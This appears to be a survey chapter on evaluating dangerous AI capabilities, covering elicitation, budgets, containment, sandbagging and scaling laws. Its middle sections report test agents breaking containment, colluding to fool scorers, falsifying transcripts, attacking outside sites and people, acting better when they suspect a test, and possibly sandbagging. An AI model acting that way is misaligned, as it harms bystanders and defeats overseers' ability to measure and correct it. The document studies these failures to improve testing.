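Once these methods have produced a long list of abilities, evaluators want to know how much is still missing. This is called the coverage problem. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count species, because some species never turn up in their samples. They estimate what they missed by looking at the species that turned up only once.

The Good–Turing estimate gives the approximate chance that the next probe of a model will reveal a new ability. Suppose testers probe a model 200 times, each probe reveals one ability, and they find 46 different abilities. Of these, 20 appeared once, 10 appeared twice, and the other 16 account for the remaining 160 probes. If any one of the 200 probes had come last, it would have revealed something new only if its ability appeared in no other probe. That is true of 20 probes, so the estimated chance that the next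 probe will reveal a new ability is 20/200, or 10%.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with N independent probes, the estimate is off by at most 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N), with probability at least 1 − γ. At 95% confidence (γ = 0.05), this bound is about 36 percentage points for 200 probes, which is useless, and about five for 10,000 probes. These are worst-case figures, and the estimate will often be closer.

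A related method, Chao1, estimates how many kinds are missing. It squares the number of kinds seen once, then divides by double the number seen twice. Here that gives 20²/(2 × 10), an estimate of at least 20 missing abilities. *The Rest is Silence* (2025) used the method to estimate how many composers and chants were missing from music catalogues.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied this reasoning to language models. They asked models for 20 mathematical theorems at a time, 30,000 times, checked the names against reference sources, and merged different names for the same theorem. They then used a smoothed version of the Good–Turing method to predict how many more theorems would appear with 100 times as many queries. GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o (868 versus 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 versus 1,189). Across the experiments,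 models typically showed only 20–50% of the knowledge the researchers estimated they had.

The method did well when Li and colleagues hid part of the data and predicted what was in it. But those checks extended the sample by at most three times its size, far short of 100 times. Some of the longer extrapolations cannot be right. For one Mistral model, the method estimated 1,723 known diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 known diseases of all kinds, even though the second category includes the first.

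Theorems are also much easier to count than dangerous abilities. Li and colleagues note that their method needs separate, verifiable items, and that even proof techniques would be hard to count. If testers treat "writes exploits" as one ability, they will get a very different estimate than if they count each type of exploit separately.

The assumption that probes are independent is also doubtful. Red-teamers return to familiar weaknesses, which makes a search look more complete than it is. Automated Capability Discovery departs from independence in the opposite direction, because it shows the scientist model earlier tasks and tells it to propose something different. If a test gives a model no tools, an ability that requires them cannot appear, however many probes the testers run.

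Attackers don't choose their prompts at random either. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses test queries to predict how often a known behaviour will appear once a model has many more users. The method depends on future queries resembling the test queries, which is reasonable for ordinary users but much less so for someone searching for the one prompt that works. A 10% chance of finding something new also doesn't measure how dangerous the finding might be.

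After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of the scientist's proposals were still new, so the search was unfinished. Even a rate of zero would not have shown that it was complete, because the scientist might have run out of ideas. Similar results from repeated runs with the same scientist don't establish good coverage either. Three shorter runs with GPT-4o as the scientist produced similar collections of tasks, but when Lu and colleagues made Claude 3.5 Sonnet the scientist and kept GPT-4o as the subject, it found 2,873 new tasks. These covered many of the same topics and added others that GPT-4o had not explored, such as languages for species that communicate by echolocation. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several different models as scientists.

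## Measuring a model at its strongest

A model may fail a test because it cannot do the task or because the tester did not give it a good enough chance. A success shows that the model can do the task at least some of the time, unless the answers leaked or the model found a shortcut. A test score is therefore a lower bound on a model's ability, and an attacker with more skill, money or patience than the tester may get the same model to do more.

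Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test measured and what the same model can do with better elicitation. To narrow the gap, testers can improve the prompt, connect the model to better tools, let it work longer, give it more attempts, or train it further. They may also have to deal with a model that detects it is being tested and performs below its ability as a result.

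How hard testers should try to draw out a model's capabilities depends on which attackers they are worried about. Stelling and colleagues gave one company 75% on this point because it promises to match its elicitation to the resources of the attackers in its threat models. But the company gives little detail about those resources, so outsiders can't easily check whether it tried hard enough.

### Prompts, tools and scaffolding

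Prompts are the easiest thing to change. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights. On five simulated networks, every model tested scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. Because a hint supplies part of the solution, success with hints suggests how a model might perform for someone who already knows where to look, but doesn't show that it could attack a network alone.

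An agent also needs a scaffold, the software that runs its loop, gives it access to tools and helps it keep track of its work. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used public comparisons on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, to estimate that agents kept about 53% of their score with a weaker scaffold and about 69% with poorer tools. But these comparisons also changed the model. The scaffold comparison replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the tool comparison replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o, so the effects of scaffold and tools alone are probably smaller.

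A tool helps only if it supplies something the model lacks. Web browsing accounted for a good part of gpt-oss's improvement on OpenAI's biology tests, but in the hacking challenges the model didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. OpenAI also tried a scaffold in which the model proposed several next steps and chose the best one. This raised the score by four percentage points at most.

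### More computation per attempt

Testers usually limit how many tokens (small pieces of text) a model may read and write during a task. A model that reaches the limit fails, even if it was making progress. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of the hacking tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the limit, so each equal gain required doubling the limit. Even so, an attempt with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

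AISI tested models with up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, its simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens, but a tester who stopped at 10 million would have seen it fail every time.

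The shape of the curve helps testers interpret a score. If a model is still improving when its tokens run out, a larger budget would probably raise the score. The first version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that the newer version levelled off before the limit, after completing most but not all of the steps, so something other than the budget was probably limiting its score.

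McFadyen and colleagues at AISI also tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They compared three ways of changing how much computation the models used or how they used it. The table shows the average gains in percentage points, except for HealthBench's gain from a larger budget, which is in HealthBench points.

| Benchmark | Larger token budget | Repeated submissions | Ten short attempts instead of one long one |
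|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |

The column for larger budgets compares results at the budget testers normally use with results at the largest one McFadyen and colleagues tried. The column for repeated submissions compares a model's first answer with the best one it submitted during the same attempt. The last column shows the effect of splitting a fixed total budget ten ways. The FrontierMath figures are unreliable because they come from only 12 of the benchmark's problems.

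Larger budgets added little in software engineering, but testers in that field already use large ones. When AISI compared 1 million tokens with 10 million, performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25%. On HealthBench, extra tokens barely helped even though the usual budget is tiny. AISI's explanation is that computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. If that is right, tests with a tight budget will underestimate hacking ability more than biological knowledge. This is consistent with one gpt-oss result, in which taking the model's most common answer over many attempts did not improve its score on a multiple-choice biology test.

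Newer models also make better use of large token budgets, so a fixed limit can understate their abilities more than those of older models. AISI estimated that with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could complete, with 80% reliability, hacking tasks that take an expert about two hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate was 14 hours. AISI still uses the lower limit to track progress over time, because without it the latest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate how long a task they can handle.

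Irregular, which worked with AISI on the hacking tasks, suggests choosing a budget based on the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very small budget almost nothing succeeds, so this cost is high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is a good guide to what an attacker with limited money would spend, but a government that badly wants to get into one network might spend far more.

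### Repeated attempts

An attacker often needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

The formula applies to a single task, and it can be badly wrong when p is an average over tasks. Suppose a model averages 10% on a benchmark. If it has a 10% chance on every task, ten attempts at each will solve about 65% of them. If it always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, ten attempts will still solve 10%. Testers therefore need to run repeated attempts, or at least look at the results task by task.

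Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to gpt-oss's results on professional-level hacking challenges and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of them. They thought this many attempts might be practical for a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden in a live system.

The attacker also has to recognise a success. McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its submissions was correct. In the tests where models weren't told whether each answer was right, counting only the first or last submission lowered scores on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. A hacker gets such feedback by running the exploit, which either works or doesn't. Someone following a model's laboratory instructions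 may wait much longer to find out whether they worked.

Splitting the token budget into more attempts can also lower a model's score. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, because each attempt had only a tenth of the tokens.

If every attempt fails, testers can still calculate how high the true success rate might be. They solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p, the success rate at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. For ten attempts, p is about 26%, so ten failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a model that succeeds one time in four. For longer runs the limit is roughly 3/n, so testers need about 300 failures in a row to rule out a success rate above 1%. The limit holds only for the prompt, tools and budget they used.

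The same calculation works when every run succeeds. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's Zero Energy range in all 12 runs. At 95% confidence, its true success rate under those conditions is at least 78%. GPT-5.6 Sol did not complete the range in any attempt, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026).

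A mix of successes and failures leaves more doubt about a model's true success rate. Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. The newer version completed it in six of ten, which is compatible with 26% to 88%. These two results alone don't establish that the newer version was better. Its completion of Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, is stronger evidence.

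### Further training

Testers can also change the model itself. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own training methods to see what an attacker could do with gpt-oss if they had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they also trained it to answer questions using a web browser and to find errors that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. For cyberattacks, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges.

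The biology scores rose substantially after fine-tuning. The released model scored zero on long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. Much of this gain came from removing refusals, so it reflects the safeguards more than new knowledge. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols.

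Training improved hacking much less. The score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its score. It mostly failed for more general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon, and it had already been trained extensively to work as an agent.

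OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" threshold in either domain. On most of the tests, the model also scored below o3, which OpenAI had already placed below that threshold. These results contributed to the decision to release the weights.

This kind of test is especially important for an open-weight model, because attackers can fine-tune it too and the developer can't take it back. But the test doesn't establish the limit of what the model can do. Wallace and colleagues point out that they had limited training data, used simple scaffolds, and did not restore the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. An attacker can also wait for better training methods and apply them to the same weights.

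### From a small test to millions of uses

A test may contain a few hundred prompts, while people send popular models billions of requests a day. A behavior too rare to appear in the test could therefore happen regularly after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic and two other institutions, presents a way to estimate this risk from the test alone.

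The method relies on the fact that prompts can fail by different margins. If a model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000 and complies once, a single try will almost certainly look safe. The researchers call the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. They can measure it by sampling many answers to the same prompt. A cheaper way is to choose one particular harmful answer and calculate how likely the model is to write it. The forecast then takes four steps:

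1. Measure the elicitation probability, p, of every prompt in the test.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between them and the logarithm of how rare such a score is, for example one prompt in 100 or one in 1,000.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release, and convert the score back to a probability.

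The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, these values follow a Gumbel distribution, which makes the line approximately straight. The researchers assume that elicitation scores behave this way.

As an invented example, suppose the best prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of getting the harmful answer, and the best in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On the fitted line, it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The best prompt in 10,000 would then work about 0.2% of the time, and the best in 100,000 about 1.7% of the time, even though none of the original 1,000 prompts would have looked dangerous.

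The researchers can also forecast the chance that at least one prompt succeeds when users try each prompt once. This is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), the formula for repeated attempts with a different probability for each prompt. With enough prompts, this chance can be large even if each prompt is very unlikely to succeed.

To check the forecasts, the researchers used a model to generate prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts outside the factor of ten must therefore have been off by a factor of thousands on average. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did worse,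 with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. The method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the most effective prompt would work more than half the time.

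These results are good enough to warn a developer that a rare failure is likely, but not to certify that a model is safe. The largest simulated deployment had 500,000 prompts, so a forecast for billions of prompts goes well beyond what the researchers checked. Because the line depends on only ten scores, a few unusual prompts can change it a lot. Attackers who adapt their prompts to the model can also make the forecast too low.

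### What outside testers can see

Outside testers often can't use the less resource-intensive version of this method, because it requires the probabilities the model assigns to words, and many testers see only the words. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to make it clearer what access testers had.

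| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: testers send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | Minor updates and models that pose little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: testers also see some internal data, such as word probabilities | Substantial | Models with a significant jump in capability |
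| AL3 | White-box: testers can examine the model's internal workings in full and fine-tune it | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the test results |

The information can include details of the training data, the developer's own test results and how the safeguards work. Testers also need time to fix faulty tests and try better prompts. Some testers get more than 20 working days, but AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

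Black-box testers can learn a lot if the developer gives them a version of the model that doesn't refuse. For example, AISI tested the Astra models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards disabled. But black-box testers can't fine-tune the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that fine-tuning and direct edits to a model's internal activity can both draw out abilities that researchers had deliberately hidden. Black-box testers could miss such an ability however many prompts they try.

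Deeper access also creates risks for the developer. Testers could leak trade secrets or details that help attackers get around the safeguards, and the company needs staff to supervise them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this with controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements, as other industries do. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for AI, companies should give outside testers "appropriate" access, but the code does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues offer their own interpretation, which matches their three levels to phrases in the code and treats black-box access as current "best practice".

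### Academic tests of older models

Many academic researchers test models that are well behind the best ones available. Gringras and Salahshoor searched for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026, in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. They found 18,574 that tested a model. In 12,668 of these, they could compare the tested models with the best public model at the time of the test, using an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

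The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap grew by about four points a year. However, most papers don't include test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor often had to estimate them. Among the 746 papers that included a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Either the estimated dates exaggerate the gap, or researchers who report their methods carefully also tend to use newer models.

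The papers also include little about elicitation. Only 21.2% of the full texts on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, disclosed whether the researchers had turned reasoning on. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that just over half of all the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A policymaker who reads that AI can't do something may therefore be reading about a cheap, older model with no tools and one chance to answer. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun the studies, so they don't know how many conclusions would change with a better model or better elicitation.

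## Keeping the test safe and its result truthful

To see a model at its strongest, testers give it good tools, a large budget and few restrictions. Under those conditions an agent can do real damage during the test, and in the summer and autumn of 2026 several did. Capable models can also react to the test by cheating, behaving better than usual or, in principle, failing on purpose.

### The attack on Hugging Face

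OpenAI's incident began in early July 2026, when the company launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the benchmark that includes some impossible tasks. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. According to Cybersecurity Dive, OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between agents, but the agents found ways to get both. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

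About 1,200 agents made contact on an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they expected the scorer to read each agent's transcript, the record of its actions, and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds started looking for ways to fool or alter the scoring, and one agent handed out many of the assignments.

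The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and about 700 agents joined it, even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were worried about.

The incident also shows how a test result can be misleading. Some agents worked together on the intended solutions, so one agent's success could depend on help from others. Agents also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some falsification, all of it on a small scale. Evaluators therefore need records that the agents can't alter. Cheating also occurs outside OpenAI's tests. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in every one of its cyber capability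 evaluations.

METR's figures are estimates. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which often made mistakes. Their data was also missing a small part of the activity. OpenAI has since said it will restrict internet access, isolate its test environments more thoroughly and put more resources into monitoring agents' written reasoning.

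### AISI's incident and the changes that followed

Two weeks later, AISI had an incident of its own. Unlike OpenAI, it had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools as a real attacker would. It had also turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included such actions.

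In the most serious case, an agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. It submitted malicious code to a public project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. The activity began on July 25. Nobody was monitoring the test as it ran, and AISI noticed the activity on July 28, when its general security system flagged unusual traffic. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

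In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable by permitted means. Since impossible tasks also contributed to OpenAI's incident, checking that a task can be solved makes a test safer as well as fairer. That check would not have prevented all the misbehavior here, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI also hadn't told the agents not to deceive people, because this had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

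AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On October 1, in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it announced that it had made the three changes it had promised in August and could resume most of its testing:

- **Internet access:** AISI planned detailed network controls for its cyber ranges, and staff now have to justify giving agents access to the internet.
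- **Live monitoring:** new monitoring is meant to flag or block out-of-scope actions while a test is running.
- **Test design:** evaluators should assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, limit in advance what it could do, and check that the intended solution works.

Anthropic had trouble with outside testing too. In four earlier incidents, all in cyber tests built by the same partner, the testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic later searched its transcripts for signs of internet access, used Claude to review 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found no other cases as severe. According to The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026), the company paused outside cyber testing of unreleased models for about a month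 and resumed it with new safeguards.

Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three more incidents in October, involving the company Trajectory Labs. The agents probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated staff but accessed no private data. This happened during an alignment evaluation, so testers need strict containment for more than just hacking tests.

### Realism against containment

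A realistic cyber test needs to give the agent open internet access. Attackers can research their target, download software and contact the target's employees, so an agent that can do none of this may get a low score that doesn't reflect what an attacker could achieve with it. But any connection that lets an agent do these things also lets it reach people who never agreed to take part in the test.

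The safest alternative is to simulate everything outside the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, did this when they studied AISI's incident. They let models continue the attack, but a simulator without internet access wrote the response to every action, so nothing the models did could affect anyone. But GPT-6 Astra showed so much awareness of the simulation that the researchers left it out of part of the study. They couldn't be confident that its behaviour there would be evidence of its behaviour elsewhere.

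Disguising a test environment is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported an experiment in which it put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed environment for running software. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. Removing more clues would help, but every tool or file that makes an environment useful can also be a clue.

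Clear instructions are easy to add and don't make a test less realistic. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted Mythos 5 when it was about to submit the malicious code. They gave it a summary of its earlier work, of the kind agents routinely use to keep track of long tasks, and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. That is a large improvement, but far from good enough when a failure could hurt someone. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, likewise warns testers not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limited permissions, credentials that expire quickly, and rehearsals of the emergency shutdown. AISI (2026)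 also holds that the environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves.

Live monitoring preserves some of the realism because testers can allow an action and still step in. But if the monitor stops a run at the first suspicious step, testers don't learn whether the attack would have worked, and the score could be too low. A monitor that relies on an agent's written reasoning can also miss an attack. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model's reasoning contained a false justification for it.

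For most capability tests, the best compromise is probably a closed network containing the tools an attacker would download. This setup can't test steps that depend on live websites or real people, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password. Testers can study those steps separately, with volunteers or simulated targets, but they then have to estimate how well the model would combine them with the rest of the attack.

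### How models act when they recognise a test

Recognising a test could affect both what a model does and how well it does it. The evidence from the 2026 incidents is mostly about propensity, meaning what a model tends to do.

A model that concludes the people around it are simulated may treat an attack on them as harmless. Mythos 5 often justified its attack this way, frequently on poor grounds. For example, it inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, but a human programmer who uses such tools would have the same file.

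But a model that suspects someone is testing its alignment tends to behave better. Järviniemi and colleagues tested seven models in the restarted scenario. Six frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. After reading its reasoning, the researchers suspected this was partly because it noted more often that it might be in an alignment test. They also found that Anthropic's recent models showed more of this awareness than its older ones. A newer model can therefore get a better behaviour score without being safer in use.

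GPT-6 Astra behaved far better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's decoy tests. But in September 2026, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The tests differ in many ways, so the contrast may not be due to Astra recognising that it was being tested. Still, either result alone would give a poor idea of how Astra behaves in general.

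Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking bad behaviour seriously even when a model has written that its surroundings are simulated, partly because some models also write this in real use. Good behaviour from a model that has recognised the test is weaker evidence. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could appear benign in a test and act differently after release. It adds that a model may recognise a test without writing this down. Counting the transcripts that mention a test therefore gives only a minimum for how often a model recognises one.

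Järviniemi and colleagues measured whether models attacked, so their results don't show whether recognising a test changes scores for ability. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents clearly knew they were being scored and went to extraordinary lengths to raise their score. The more immediate danger in hacking tests therefore seems to be that cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. But a model might respond differently to a test of biological weapons knowledge if it had learned that a high score leads to tighter restrictions.

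### Telling inability from deliberate failure

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Better prompts and tools can correct ordinary under-elicitation, but a sandbagging model could fail however well the testers prompt it. Its written reasoning may reveal the sandbagging, though a model that can recognise a test without mentioning it in that reasoning might also be able to sandbag without mentioning it.

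A test score can sometimes suggest that a model is deliberately underperforming. Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Random guessing would get about 25 right, and would score 10 or lower less than once in 5,000 tests. A model that scores 10 can probably identify many of the correct answers and is avoiding them. However, a more careful model could avoid detection by aiming for 25, or for its predecessor's score.

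Testers can also give a model similar tasks in two settings, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work. If the model does worse in the apparent test, it may be deliberately underperforming. Detecting small differences takes many tasks. If a model solves about half the tasks in each setting, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 14 percentage points with 100 tasks per setting and about three with 2,000. The comparison also fails if the model recognises both settings as tests.

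Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings to deal with cases where the model recognises a test without saying so. One technique is steering, in which researchers change a model's internal activity while it runs. They can try to suppress the activity associated with recognising a test and see whether the score rises. They also need to make unrelated changes of similar size for comparison, because any interference can affect performance.

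Further training can also help show whether a model is hiding an ability. If it is, it should improve abruptly after a little training on correct solutions, while a model that lacks the ability has to learn it. OpenAI's extra training barely raised gpt-oss's hacking score, which suggests that the original score was not low on purpose. But training that only rewards success can miss a sandbagging model, because a model that always fails never gets a reward to learn from. Testers should therefore include worked solutions in the training, then test the model on different tasks so that it can't just repeat what it was shown.

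A low score is most convincing when further training doesn't suddenly raise it, suppressing the model's recognition that it is being tested doesn't change it, and the same checks have caught other models that were sandbagging. Researchers can test these checks in an auditing game, where one team prepares models that may be hiding an ability and another team tries to identify them. AISI used one in 2025 to evaluate ten detection methods. But in these games people hide the abilities on purpose, and a model that learned to sandbag during its own training might do it in a way that none of the methods was designed to find.

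## Predicting abilities from the training run

Testers can examine a model only after it has been trained. Developers would like to know what a large training run will produce before they pay for it. They can forecast a model's average prediction error quite well, but it is much harder to predict a particular ability, such as writing exploits, from that error.

### Scaling laws

Researchers measure prediction error as loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". You take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to "chocolate" after reading "I really like", do the same for every other token, and average the results. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, 25% gives 1.39, and 100% gives 0. The unit is the nat, and some researchers call loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

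A scaling law describes how loss falls as developers use more computation:

L(C) = L∞ + a·C^(−b)

Here C is the computation used in training, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and L(C) is the resulting loss. L∞ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computation, because text is not perfectly predictable. The constant a sets the size of the loss that computation can remove, and b sets how quickly that loss shrinks as C grows. Researchers train a series of small models, fit the three constants to the results, and extend the curve to predict the loss of the model they want to build.

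If b is 0.05, for example, ten times as much computation removes about 11% of the removable loss, and halving that loss takes about a million times as much computation. The improvement is slow but very regular. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) cites such curves spanning more than seven orders of magnitude.

The constants in a fitted curve hold only for a particular way of training. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public datasets and model recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025. They estimated that better data had made training 12 times as compute-efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times. The experiments were small and used fairly easy benchmarks, but they suggest that a curve fitted to last year's methods will underestimate next year's model.

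Even with a perfect forecast of loss, you can't tell which tasks a model will master, because loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose a model learns arithmetic, and the probability it gives the correct digit rises from 10% to 90%. If only one token in 100,000 is such a digit, the average loss falls by about 0.00002, too little to notice on the curve. A larger fall might come from thousands of tiny improvements in grammar and style.

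### The dispute over emergence

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph, the score stays near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rises sharply. Versions of GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion weights and about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ FLOP, so the threshold depended on the model family as well as the task.

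A long run of failures could badly mislead researchers. On Word in Context, which tests whether models understand what a word means in a given sentence, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed trying a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later did better than chance with the same basic design, trained with about eight times as much computation.

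Some elicitation techniques also worked only on large models. Asking a model to write out its intermediate steps helped only models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. One form of training on written instructions worsened the performance of models with 8 billion weights or fewer, but improved that of a model with 68 billion. A developer who tried these techniques only on small models might have abandoned them.

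In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tasks. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they replaced all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones and found mostly smooth improvement.

Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If the scorer accepts only a completely correct answer, the model's chance of success is p²⁰.

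| Accuracy on each step | Average number of correct steps | Chance that all 20 are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

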